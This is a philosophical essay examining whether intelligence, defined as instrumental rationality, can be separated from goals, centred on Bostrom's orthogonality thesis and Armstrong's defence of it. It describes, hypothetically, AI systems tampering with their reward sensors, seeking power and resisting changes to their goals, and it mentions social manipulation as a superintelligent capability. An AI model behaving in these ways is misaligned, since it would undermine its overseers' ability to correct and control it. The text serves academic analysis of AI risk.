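# Intelligence as Instrumental Rationality, and Whether It Can Be Separated from Goals

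## Intelligence, goals and the claim that they are independent

Instrumental rationality is the ability to choose means well, given one's goals and what one knows, without judging the goals themselves. Many economists, computer scientists and philosophers treat intelligence as the same thing or something close to it. On their view, an intelligent being is good at getting what it wants, whatever that is. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) builds on this idea to argue that an artificial mind with almost any degree of intelligence could have almost any goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. The thesis matters in debates about the dangers of advanced AI because, if it is true, nobody can count on a very intelligent machine to have decent aims.

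To check whether intelligence and goals are independent, one has to know how able an agent is and, separately, what it wants. This can be difficult to tell from behavior. Someone who loses a game of chess may be a weak player who tried to win or a strong player who lost on purpose, say to encourage a child. An onlooker who knows that the player wanted to win can conclude that the player is weak, and one who knows that the player is strong can suspect that the loss was deliberate. An onlooker who knows neither can conclude very little from the result.

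### Agents, goals and utility

An agent is anything that perceives and acts. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) applies the word to people, robots, companies, nations and even thermostats. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach a final goal. Filing a tax return, Bostrom's example, is an instrumental goal for most people. For the strong player who loses on purpose, losing is an instrumental goal and the child's pleasure is the final one, or at least closer to final.

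Decision theorists put goals into numbers. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. Agents seldom know for certain what an act will lead to, so the theory multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, given the act, and adds up the results. The sum is the act's expected utility:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

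Here A is the act and o runs over the possible outcomes. The rational choice is the act with the highest sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. Its two sets of utilities can stand for two different walkers:

| | Dry, with umbrella | Wet | Dry, hands free | Expected utility of taking it | Expected utility of leaving it |
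|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First walker | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| Second walker | 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 |

Both walkers rank the three outcomes in the same order and do the sum correctly, yet the first should take the umbrella and the second should leave it. A neighbour who sees someone set out without an umbrella could therefore be seeing the second walker choosing well, the first walker after getting the sum wrong, or the first walker acting on a different forecast. Leaving the umbrella becomes the better choice for the first walker once the chance of rain falls below one half.

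The theory doesn't require utilities to reflect self-interest, so a utility function can rank a gift to charity above a lavish dinner. Utilities also have no natural unit. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change its choices. So there is no clear sense in which 10 units for one person equal 10 units for another, which makes it hard to compare the skill of agents with different goals by adding up the utility each one secures.

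The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that if an agent's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, an observer can describe the agent as maximising expected utility, even if the agent has no list of utilities in its head. One condition is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

### Hume on reason and desire

The separation of goals from the reasoning that serves them is much older than this mathematics. Its best-known statement is in David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*, in the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*. Hume set out to prove that reason alone can never move anyone to act and can never oppose a passion, by which he meant any desire, aversion or emotion. He divided reasoning into two kinds. Demonstration deals with abstract relations, as in mathematics, and affects conduct only when someone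 has a use for the answer. A merchant, for example, totals his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes. Reasoning from experience deals with causes and effects, and it redirects people who already want something. If they care about neither the cause nor the effect, learning how the two are connected does not move them. Hume also argued that only an impulse can resist an impulse, so reason, which supplies none, cannot hold back a desire. He concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

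Hume's second argument was that a desire cannot conflict with the truth because, unlike a belief, it does not represent the world, any more than being thirsty or tall does. He allowed that people may call a desire unreasonable in two cases, when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or when the person has chosen means that will not achieve the end. Even then, he put the fault in the judgement. Someone who longs for a fruit because of its supposed flavour stops longing for it on learning that they were wrong about the flavour. Where there is no such mistake, Hume held that it is "not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world" to a scratched finger.

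Both of Hume's cases are errors of belief, but philosophers today usually require more of instrumental rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes it as adopting suitable means to one's ends. On this account, a person is incoherent if they intend an end, believe that reaching it depends on intending a certain means now, and refuse to intend that means. Someone who is coherent in this sense can still fail, as when a man who wants a gin and tonic mistakes petrol for gin and mixes it with tonic.

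A stronger doctrine is that instrumental rationality is the whole of practical rationality. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* reports that this view was once common and is often attributed to Hume. Defining intelligence as skill with means does not require accepting it. One can believe that reason also judges ends and still use the word "intelligence" only for the part of reason that finds means.

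### From rationality to a definition of intelligence

Economists turned the division into a working assumption. Herbert Simon was an economist and psychologist who helped found AI research. In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, he called behaviour substantively rational when it is suited to achieving given goals under given conditions. On this definition, what is rational depends on the actor "in only a single respect - his goals", and the environment determines the rest. His example was finding the cheapest diet that stays within stated limits for protein, vitamins, minerals and calories. When food prices are known, the problem has one answer, which a standard algorithm can find.

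Simon thought psychologists usually meant something else by rationality, namely behaviour that results from appropriate deliberation. He called this procedural rationality. The two notions differ when nobody can compute the best act, as in chess. He reported that expert players seldom consider as many as 100 branches of the tree of possible moves. They draw on a large memory of familiar patterns and stop searching when a move looks good enough. A player who wanted to lose could use the same memory and selective search, but would need a different idea of "good enough".

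John McCarthy, who gave the field of AI its name, applied the idea to machines in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007). He defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes physical strength and money, which also help in achieving goals. McCarthy answered "Not yet" to the question of whether there is a solid definition that does not refer to human intelligence, because researchers could not say in general which computations they wanted to call intelligent.

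The computer scientist Rich Sutton had a different worry about McCarthy's wording. He asked what a goal is and how anyone knows that a system has one. As Matuschak recounts in *Rich Sutton*, he took from the philosopher Daniel Dennett the answer that a system has a goal when an observer understands it better through its outcomes than through its mechanism. A homeowner does well to think of a thermostat as trying to hold a temperature, but a technician repairing it does better to think about its parts.

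Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, calls intelligence "the ability to act successfully" and values thinking and learning for what they contribute to it. He equates this with what economists call rationality, but he rejects perfect maximisation of expected utility as an aim for AI because no machine can achieve it, even in chess. He proposed bounded optimality instead, which means finding the program that does best in a given class of environments, out of all those that a machine with finite speed and memory can run. Which program is best still depends on the objective. When Russell offered a similar definition of machine intelligence in his Reith Lectures, a mailing-list reader, Schaffer (2021), in *Russell on "Living with artificial intelligence"*, asked whether a drill press is intelligent, since it reliably makes holes. One can reply that making the hole is the carpenter's objective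 and not the machine's, but then the definition needs a test of whose objective it is.

AI researchers define intelligence in terms of goals more often than psychologists do. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about 70 definitions. Ten of the eighteen by AI researchers mention goals or ends, compared with about five of the thirty-five by psychologists, who more often mention learning, judgement, abstract thought or adaptation. Some psychologists do refer to goals. Robert Sternberg, for example, equated intelligence with skill in achieving whatever one wants in life within one's own society. Cyril Burt, by contrast, wanted a measure of intellect that would rule out the effects of "the child's zeal, interest, industry". As in the chess problem, a pupil's poor mark may be due to lack of interest rather than lack of ability.

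### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's thesis is that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ...", meaning that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle accompany "more or less any final goal". This can be pictured as a graph with intelligence on one axis, final goals on the other, and a possible agent at every point. These agents include a superintelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and one whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips.

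Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very simple system might have no room for very complex goals, and an intelligent mind that could alter itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also does not claim that it would be easy for engineers to give a machine any goal they liked. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong considers the thesis false if taken literally and defends a narrower version, which excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence or are too complex for it to work with.

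Hume's view would help the thesis by blocking the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent must form certain moral beliefs, which must then move it to act. But Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume is wrong and some beliefs can motivate by themselves, because a strong enough standing desire might override those beliefs, or a highly intelligent agent might never form them.

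People have interpreted the thesis as claims of different strengths. The essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes three: that strange pairings of intelligence and goals are possible, that unfriendly AI is a substantial risk, and that an agent's intelligence gives no information about its goals. Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments mainly support the first. Yet in the essay's small poll, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply no relationship between intelligence and goals, or only an extremely weak one. Some may have meant only that neither logically implies the other, and when the wording changed, 10 of 13 chose options about possibility.

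The strength of the thesis depends mainly on what "intelligence" means. If it means skill at finding means to an end, Armstrong observes that the thesis is trivially true of an AI with an explicit utility function, because its programmers can replace the function and leave the planning unchanged. Neural networks and humans have no separate utility function to replace, so he has to argue for those cases in other ways. If "intelligence" means general intelligence, it covers the whole range of human-like cognitive abilities, which on some accounts includes reflecting on one's goals. The thesis then implies that an agent could be excellent at such reflection and still hold almost any goal, which is a much stronger claim. Müller and Cannon (2022), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, contend that a familiar argument for existential risk from AI uses the word in both senses, because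 its prediction of superintelligence requires general intelligence and its appeal to orthogonality requires the instrumental kind.

The idea of a "level" of intelligence also assumes that intelligence falls on a single scale. Russell doubts that AI systems can be placed on one. He points out that a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, and that the reverse is true of a chess program.

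### Two questions about skill and goals

For Bostrom's graph to work, a given height on the intelligence axis has to mean the same thing for the sand-counter as for the paperclip-maker, so it must be possible to describe skill without naming a goal, or nearly so. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* calls his definition "shaky" on this point, since skill at prediction and planning may be hard to separate from the results that one is trying to predict and plan. Chess strength, for example, seems to have a goal built in, because without the rule that checkmate wins, there is nothing for a strong player to be strong at. But a player who can see which moves win can often see which moves lose, and can use that foresight to pursue either result. If most skill is like this, measuring it requires some goal but no particular one, and the thesis keeps its meaning. But if what counts as a good prediction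 or a good plan changes from goal to goal, it is unclear what it would mean for two agents to be equally intelligent and want different things.

Even a sound definition would leave open whether anyone can measure skill and goals separately enough to find out how they are related. Observers see the result an agent achieves, which depends on both ability and motivation. Simon describes an experiment in which people guess the next symbol in a random series that is 70 per cent X's and 30 per cent O's, with a reward for each correct guess. Always guessing X would be right 70 per cent of the time, but almost nobody does this. People look for a pattern, guess X about as often as it turns up, and are right 58 per cent of the time. Simon treats the gap as a failure of rationality. The reward makes that a natural reading, but Simon's reading depends on the assumption that people cared about the reward.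 Someone who cared more about finding the pattern than about the money might guess in the same way.

Judging goals by results has the reverse weakness. Armstrong adopts the informal rule that an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions, so an agent that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances has ice cream among its goals. This rule suits competent agents, but an agent that wanted ice cream just as much and kept failing to make it would not count as having that goal. A survey of agents that used this rule would find goals mostly among the capable ones, because the results of the incapable ones would not reveal their goals.

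## How Bostrom and Armstrong define intelligence

Shortly before he states the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom says he will use "intelligence" to mean roughly "the capacity for instrumental reasoning". A page later he calls it "something like instrumental rationality", by which he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Means-ends reasoning is working out which steps would bring about a result. It relies on prediction, because comparing two routes to a result requires foreseeing where each one leads. The words "in general" suggest a skill that carries over from one sort of problem to another, unlike a chess program's skill.

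The words "roughly" and "something like" suggest that Bostrom did not intend a strict definition. He needs it for only one step of his argument, which is that a search for the best plan can serve any goal. He therefore pictures intelligence and goals as separate axes of a graph. Philosophers still use the definition. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the orthogonality thesis in nearly the same terms, saying that an AI system that is very good at means-ends reasoning need not care about human welfare or have any other particular final goal.

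### Why Bostrom avoids the word "rationality"

Some philosophers use "rationality" in what Bostrom calls a "normatively thicker" sense, in which a rational person must also have reasonable aims. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man with "Future-Tuesday-Indifference". The man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way unless they fall on a Tuesday. He minds pain on a Tuesday as much as anyone does when it happens, but he never minds the prospect of it.

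Suppose that on a Sunday this man has to choose between an operation on Tuesday without anaesthetic and one on Wednesday that will leave him slightly sore. He picks Tuesday. Given what he cares about, this is no mistake, because he is indifferent to Tuesday's agony and wants to avoid being sore on Wednesday. Parfit thought the preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that and needs readers to grant only that the man is "not necessarily unintelligent". He prefers a definition of intelligence that doesn't require reasonable aims because he wants to know what different kinds of systems would do, and a system with unreasonable aims could still be very powerful.

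The philosopher John Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, compares Bostrom's definition with the way economists talk about rationality. A philosopher might call someone irrational for wanting above all to count the world's blades of grass, while an economist would check only that the person has consistent preferences and acts on them. Danaher places Bostrom closer to the economists, except that Bostrom also requires great skill at getting what one wants.

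Parfit's man is a more complicated example than he seems, because his preferences change at midnight. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports an observation by the philosopher Sharon Street that, on this reading, the man's earlier selves would plot to make sure his Tuesday self suffers. Bostrom argues that agents usually have an instrumental reason to stop their final goals from changing. A very skilful planner would therefore arrange on Sunday that he could not cancel the operation on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he would look for a way around the arrangement. He could reason perfectly at every moment and still waste much of his life working against himself. His skill over the whole week depends on whether it is measured by Sunday's goals or Tuesday's.

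*The domain of orthogonality* raises a different difficulty. If the man's goal were to suffer as little as possible over his whole life, he would plan for it very badly, so his instrumental rationality is flawless only for some goals. This slightly misdescribes Parfit's case, because the man's indifference is part of what he wants, not a gap in his foresight. But the point holds for agents that do have such gaps. Someone who couldn't predict events on Tuesdays would plan well only for goals that Tuesdays don't affect.

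Bostrom allows for gaps of this kind, writing in parentheses that an agent could be superintelligent "without having full instrumental rationality in every domain". He doesn't explain the remark there, but a later passage on betting gives an example. If an agent's probabilities don't add up properly, a clever bookmaker can offer it a series of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. An agent that never bets, or never meets such a bookmaker, loses little by not fixing the flaw.

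The aside makes the definition more realistic but also looser. A "level" of intelligence has to be an overall measure that allows for weak spots, and how much a weak spot matters depends on the goal. Incoherent probabilities would seriously handicap an agent that wanted to bankrupt casinos but would barely affect one that wanted to count grains of sand. The phrase "more or less" in the thesis has to cover these cases, and *The domain of orthogonality* criticizes the thesis for relying heavily on that phrase.

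### If some beliefs can motivate by themselves

Bostrom's definition also affects how he answers critics who reject Hume's view that belief alone never moves anyone to act. They object that enough intelligence would bring beliefs that dictate some goals and rule out others. Danaher thinks the objection is strongest when combined with moral realism, the view that there are moral facts to discover.

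Bostrom describes three ways the thesis could survive, one of which is that an agent could have a standing desire strong enough to override such beliefs. A machine could be somewhat motivated by the belief that killing is wrong and still turn people into paperclips. Danaher expects a committed moral realist to reply that moral beliefs would override the desire. But that would have to be true of every possible agent, because Bostrom needs the desire to win in only some of them.

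High intelligence also might not bring the motivating beliefs with it. Danaher compares this to the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that evolution need not produce minds that form true beliefs, since false beliefs can also help an animal survive. Similarly, an agent might get what it wants without having true beliefs about everything. Danaher grants that engineers would probably try to build machines that form true beliefs. He still finds the reply hard to defeat, because Bostrom only has to show that skill at achieving goals does not guarantee true beliefs about morality in particular.

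Bostrom also suggests that someone might build a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to a belief or a desire. Danaher can barely imagine such a system. The suggestion also fits poorly with Bostrom's own definition of intelligence, because a system that predicts must have some internal state that represents what will happen, which is already close to a belief. If a system reaches its targets without such a state, an observer who calls it intelligent is judging it by its results.

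Bostrom adds that an agent could have impeccable instrumental rationality but lack a faculty needed to understand the moral facts. *The domain of orthogonality* replies that such an agent would be poor at predicting people, whose conduct depends on their morals, and therefore at achieving any goal that people might resist. This would be a serious restriction if predicting moral behaviour required accepting morality, but it probably doesn't. A historian can predict what a devout community will do on a holy day without sharing its faith, and the essay concedes that merely implicit knowledge of moral truths might not motivate an agent.

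### Armstrong's efficiency

In 2013, Armstrong thought the word "intelligence" had too many connotations and that "efficiency" would be better. He treats "superintelligence" and "superefficient algorithm" as synonyms. He cares whether an agent can effectively achieve its goals in general situations, not whether its inner process fits a particular idea of what intelligence is. He therefore defines a human-level AI as one that does any task at least as well as an average person, from composing ironic limericks to finding the best deal on Halloween costumes. A superhuman AI would exceed the best human at all or almost all tasks.

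Armstrong points out that the change of word alters how the debate sounds. It seems plausible that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all "superefficient algorithms" would accomplish the same task. He repeats an online commentator's question about how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. The question is amusing partly because a chess computer only plays chess, so "efficient" also has connotations that favour Armstrong's side.

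Armstrong's informal rule is that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. Bostrom suggests instead that for an agent to have certain motivations, they may need to be "functionally integrated with the agent's decision-processes". Bostrom thus places both skill and goals inside the agent, while Armstrong judges both by the outcomes the agent produces.

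Armstrong's approach has the advantage that an observer need not understand how the agent works. Its drawback is that having a goal becomes almost the same as being good at achieving it. Armstrong says that one can always make an agent stupider, so he thinks he has to defend the thesis only for highly intelligent agents. But by his rule, an agent made steadily stupider would at some point lose its goal along with its skill, and much of the low-intelligence end of Bostrom's graph would be empty.

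### Capacity and achievement

The two definitions can rank the same pair of agents differently. For example, two engineers might both want to bring clean water to their towns, protect them from floods and keep their bridges standing. One is brilliant but has no money, tools or staff, while the other is mediocre but has a large budget and excellent consultants. The brilliant engineer is more intelligent by Bostrom's definition, but the mediocre one is more intelligent by Armstrong's test of success, because the mediocre engineer will achieve more in almost any situation that either is likely to meet.

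Bostrom consistently distinguishes an agent's skill from the other things that help the agent. He treats acquiring resources and improving one's own mind as separate instrumental goals, and he says that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own. His example of an agent that can manage with less intelligence is the sea squirt. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain, which it doesn't need for the life it now leads.

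Armstrong also describes efficiency as the ability to solve problems effectively "given limited knowledge and resources", which suggests that the definitions can be reconciled by comparing agents with the same resources. If both engineers have the same budget, the brilliant one again does better. But this comparison requires deciding what belongs to the agent and what belongs to its situation, and consultants are a borderline case.

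Armstrong's reasoning depends on where that line falls. He imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers people's questions about the world, and connects it to a human-level AI that has some goal G. The human-level AI asks the Oracle what each possible action would lead to and picks the one that best serves G. Armstrong counts the combination as a superintelligent AI with goal G. On Bostrom's definition, one could just as well describe it as a human-level agent with a very good adviser. The choice of description affects whether the example supports a thesis about how intelligent an agent with goal G can be, though it makes no difference to someone worried about what the combination will do.

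The definitions differ more clearly when nobody can achieve the goal. Armstrong says that disproving *modus ponens*, the rule that Q follows from P and "if P then Q", would be a perfectly fine goal for an intelligent being. A logician that wanted nothing else could have an enormous capacity for reasoning, yet it would fail from every starting position. On a strict test of achievement it would have no efficiency, and on Armstrong's rule about outcomes it would not even have the goal. To keep this example, Armstrong has to mean something closer to Bostrom's capacity when he speaks of efficiency, perhaps success at the smaller tasks that the logician sets itself along the way.

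### Armstrong's argument

In Armstrong's version of the thesis, highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, apart from a few kinds that he excludes. He first defends this for agents that could exist only in theory. Any measurable goal, he says, can be turned into a signal that rewards the agent for reaching the states the goal requires. AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described mathematically, is the best possible maximiser of such rewards, up to a finite constant, and it works with any reward signal. So in theory there is a supremely capable agent for every measurable goal.

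Armstrong added the restriction to measurable goals late. In a draft he posted online, he wrote that AIXI would maximise any utility function, so the thesis seemed "trivially true" for theoretical agents. A commenter replied that this was false, because AIXI can maximise only a reward that it receives through its senses, not the amount of something in the outside world. If AIXI got its reward from a camera trained on a heap of paperclips, it could do just as well by tampering with the camera. Armstrong accepted the correction, and in the published paper he wrote only that the thesis "seems true" at this stage. AIXI therefore supports the thesis for goals about signals, but another argument is needed for goals about the world.

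AIXI is also impossible to compute, and its computable approximations need absurd amounts of computing power. To extend the argument to agents that could exist, Armstrong imagines giving an AIXI-like super-agent the task of designing and training a real-world agent. The super-agent has goal G, so it designs the agent that will be most effective at achieving G. If it can succeed, a highly intelligent agent with goal G could exist in our world, even though the super-agent itself could not.

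There is a gap in this step. The super-agent would certainly find the best real-world agent for G, but the best one might not be very good. Armstrong's conclusion holds if the super-agent succeeds, and whether it would succeed is more or less the question at issue. He therefore relies on how much a critic would have to believe. Anyone who denies the thesis, he argues, must hold that there is some goal G for which all of the following are true:

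1. No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
2. A being that had goal G and unlimited resources, intelligence and time would fail if it tried to design one.
3. A strongly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years, huge resources and great knowledge of AI.
4. A human society with ample resources that was highly motivated to achieve G itself could not do so.
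5. The same goes for any alien society.
6. No pattern of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, could train a highly efficient agent to pursue G.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce such an agent.

Armstrong acknowledges that the other claims all follow from claim 1, so a critic with a good reason to believe claim 1 needs no further argument for the rest. The list is more useful for refuting claim 1, since a counterexample to any item would do so. He thinks claim 4 is the least believable because it runs against everything we know about human nature, given the extraordinary variety of things people have organised themselves to do.

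However, they often do those things for pay or under threat, and then the task is an instrumental goal. In a note to claim 3, Armstrong suggests motivating the society with a threat of destruction. If a terrified society builds a mountain of paperclips, its final goal is to survive. By Armstrong's outward test, it still has the goal of making paperclips, because it reliably produces them. A reader who follows Bostrom will want a reason to think that something could desire paperclips for their own sake and be equally good at making them.

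Armstrong offers a design for a machine that might pursue a goal G with human-level skill. It contains a human-level AI that cares only about preserving itself, and a simple component that checks progress towards G and punishes or erases the AI if there is none. He points out that holding a gun to someone's head changes what they do but not their ability. The machine as a whole would pursue G, although the AI inside it would still want only to survive.

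### The goals that Armstrong leaves out

Before giving this argument, Armstrong excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the wish to be much less efficient. Like Bostrom, he thinks an agent with such a goal would not stay intelligent for long, and he adds that it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent. By excluding these goals, he concedes that goals and intelligence can affect each other once an agent can change itself. He argues only that agents combining the two can exist, and doesn't try to show that the two "can vary freely" over time, which he says could be hard to define.

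He also excludes the desire to impress people who want the agent to be less efficient, which widens the concession. A desire to impress people has nothing to do with intelligence in itself, and it favors inefficiency here only because of what the audience wants. With an unlucky enough audience, an agent would best achieve many ordinary goals by becoming stupid. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) addresses this by distinguishing two versions of the thesis. In the strong version, almost any pairing of goal and intelligence is possible in any environment, while the weak version requires only that each pairing be possible in some environment. The paper's own counterexamples depend on the agent's surroundings, so they count only against the strong version.

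Armstrong also leaves out goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent. An agent could not function if it took five planets' worth of material to write its goal down, or twenty years to check what the goal was. This exception may exclude most possible goals. A commenter on Armstrong's draft pointed out that if a goal is any ranking of possible world states, there are uncountably many goals, and any language can express only a vanishing fraction of them. (This assumes that there are infinitely many world states.) The commenter suggested that Armstrong was defending an "Upscalability thesis", which says that if an agent with goal G is possible, so is a significantly more intelligent agent with goal G. This claim is more modest, but it would still be a reason to worry about making an unintelligent machine with a bad goal more intelligent.

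Bostrom makes similar exceptions. He calls them "weak constraints" in the 2012 paper, and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he calls them "qualifications" that one could add to the picture. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) compares these wordings and argues that limits on memory and processing rule out so many combinations of intelligence and goals that they defeat the basic point. Read literally, the thesis probably fails for this reason. But the goals that alarm people, such as making paperclips, are very simple to state, and neither limits on memory nor Armstrong's exclusions rule them out.

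Lastly, Armstrong sets aside instrumental goals. He accepts that nearly any intelligent agent would have reason to gain power, become more intelligent and learn to cooperate. An observer can therefore infer from an agent's intelligence something about what it will try to do. Armstrong argues only that intelligence is independent of an agent's final goals.

### Is the thesis true by definition?

Defining intelligence as skill with means, and leaving out ends, may make the thesis seem true by definition. Armstrong expected this sort of complaint, at least from people who don't believe in objective moral facts and would find the thesis too obvious to need defending. He replied that many people deny it. For example, the philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that every agent is committed to respecting other agents' rights to freedom and well-being, and the computer scientist András Kornai took that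 argument as a starting point for the morality of AI.

People may deny a claim only because they use the word in another sense, so their denial doesn't show that the claim has content. A better reply is that leaving ends out of a definition doesn't show which agents can exist. The definition of an engine's power doesn't mention weight, but that doesn't mean anyone could build an engine of any power at any weight. Similarly, skill and goals could be distinct by definition and still be linked by how minds have to work.

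Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, takes this view. If aliens offered humanity enormous wealth for every paperclip it made, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. The strong form of the thesis is that an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them as people who did it for the money. This would be false if wanting paperclips required some defect, such as an inability to notice that paperclips are pointless, that also made the agent a worse planner, so Arbital presents the thesis as "empirically-true-in-practice, not true-by-definition".

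This comparison also avoids a problem in Armstrong's argument, because it doesn't require comparing skill at making paperclips with skill at curing diseases. To find out whether the paperclip-lover is at a disadvantage, one can give it and the paid workers the same resources and count the paperclips each produces. But this tests only one goal at a time, so it doesn't establish that a lover of paperclips and a lover of sand-counting can be equally intelligent in a sense that applies to both.

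The thesis could conceivably be false. A commenter on Armstrong's draft suggested that an agent might need "philosophical ability" to improve itself beyond a certain point, and that this ability might reliably lead it to adopt one particular goal. Armstrong answered that he was trying to show this was very unlikely, not impossible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* considers the thesis too weak to have much practical relevance if it claims only possibility, but allows that even this claim could be false. Researchers might discover that some property of intelligence determines a property of motivation. Such a link may seem wildly improbable, but so would the law of gravity have seemed to anyone who guessed it long before its discovery.

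*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that the thesis assumes an "absolute separation" between intelligence and values. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Because this objection is factual, it applies only if the thesis is more than a definition. It is stronger against the idea that intelligence and values are unrelated in living things than against the idea that a machine could combine great skill with a strange goal.

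The charge of triviality does hold in a narrower case. Objections such as "a truly intelligent being would see that paperclips are worthless" fail under Bostrom's definition only because he doesn't count seeing such things as part of intelligence. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) points out that leaving it out is a choice that itself involves values. Arbital replies that a machine able to enclose a star would be no less powerful if philosophers declined to call it intelligent.

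### Three meanings in Bostrom's book

A definition this narrow is safe if it is used consistently, but James Fodor (2018) argues in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* that Bostrom does not keep to it in *Superintelligence*. Fodor finds three notions of intelligence in the book. The first (p. 22) is the ability to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can perform. The second (pp. 70 and 76) is a quantity measurable on a single dimension, rather like IQ. The third (p. 107), from Bostrom's discussion of the orthogonality thesis, is skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning.

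Fodor's complaint is that Bostrom's overall argument needs all three. Bostrom predicts that a machine more intelligent than people would be better than they are at building AI, because building AI is one of the tasks that people can do. He then predicts that it would improve itself at an accelerating rate, and he writes this as an equation in which the rate of improvement depends on the current level. An equation of that kind requires a single quantity, and Fodor sees no reason why a wide assortment of human abilities should amount to one. Bostrom also expects the machine to acquire six "cognitive superpowers", among them hacking, social manipulation and technology research, which Fodor thinks would take far more than skill at planning. Fodor summarises how likely he finds each prediction under each notion:

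| Prediction | Can do what humans can do | Single measurable quantity | Skill at prediction and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast self-improvement | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| All the superpowers | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| Absurd goals | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| Goals stay unchanged | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

No column makes every prediction likely, and he thinks this defeats the argument, although he admits that the ratings are vague and subjective. A commenter replied that a few features of the mind may account for nearly all human reasoning, and that an AI could improve several abilities at once even if no single quantity underlies them. The commenter added that some famous intellectuals have understood literature and moral philosophy deeply and still had appalling aims.

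The rating for superpowers in the last column is the most open to doubt. Bostrom refers to skill at prediction and planning "in general", and a system that was outstanding at predicting how people respond to messages, and at planning which ones to send, would already be good at social manipulation. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, goes further and says he would find it hard to name any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. If he is right, the abilities in the first column are also instrumental skills.

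The single quantity is harder to do without, because the orthogonality thesis itself depends on something like it. The thesis is about levels of intelligence, which need a single scale, so it requires more than the skill at prediction and planning that Fodor thinks is enough. Bostrom's definition lists several skills but gives no rule for combining them. If a paperclip-maker predicts better than a sand-counter but plans worse, the definition doesn't settle which is more intelligent.

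## Whether prediction and planning can be scored without a goal

The forum writer Arepo, who called Bostrom's definition "shaky" in an essay, left open how to separate skill from results because the essay's arguments didn't depend on it. Comparing a sand-counter with a paperclip-maker requires separating the two, because each skill on Bostrom's list needs a score that doesn't already favour one of the goals.

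Prediction seems the easiest of these skills to score, because whether a forecast comes true doesn't usually depend on what the forecaster wants. But good forecasters give probabilities, and two forecasters seldom make the same errors. To compare them, someone has to decide how much each error counts.

### Two frost forecasters

Suppose there are four equally common kinds of day, on which the chance of frost is 0.02, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.98. Forecaster A can tell the two low-risk kinds apart but not the two high-risk kinds, so A announces the high-risk average, 0.89, on both. Forecaster B can tell only the high-risk kinds apart, so B announces the low-risk average, 0.11, on both low-risk kinds.

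Both forecasters are well calibrated, which means their probabilities match the frequencies. For example, frost follows on 89 per cent of the days when A announces 0.89. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, point out that someone who announces the long-run frequency every day is well calibrated but no help to anyone who already knows that frequency. Here that person would announce 0.5 every day.

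The Brier score, a common overall measure, is the average squared difference between the announced probability and the outcome, counting frost as 1 and no frost as 0. Lower scores are better. An announced probability of 0.8 scores 0.04 if frost comes and 0.64 if it doesn't. A and B both score 0.094 because their weaknesses mirror each other.

Suppose two people use the forecasts. A gardener can pay 1 to cover plants worth 10, while a fruit grower has to pay 9 for heating to save a crop worth 10. Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, explains that the ratio of the cost to the loss is all one needs to know about such a user. The gardener should cover the plants whenever the chance of frost is above 0.1, and the grower should turn on the heating only when it is above 0.9.

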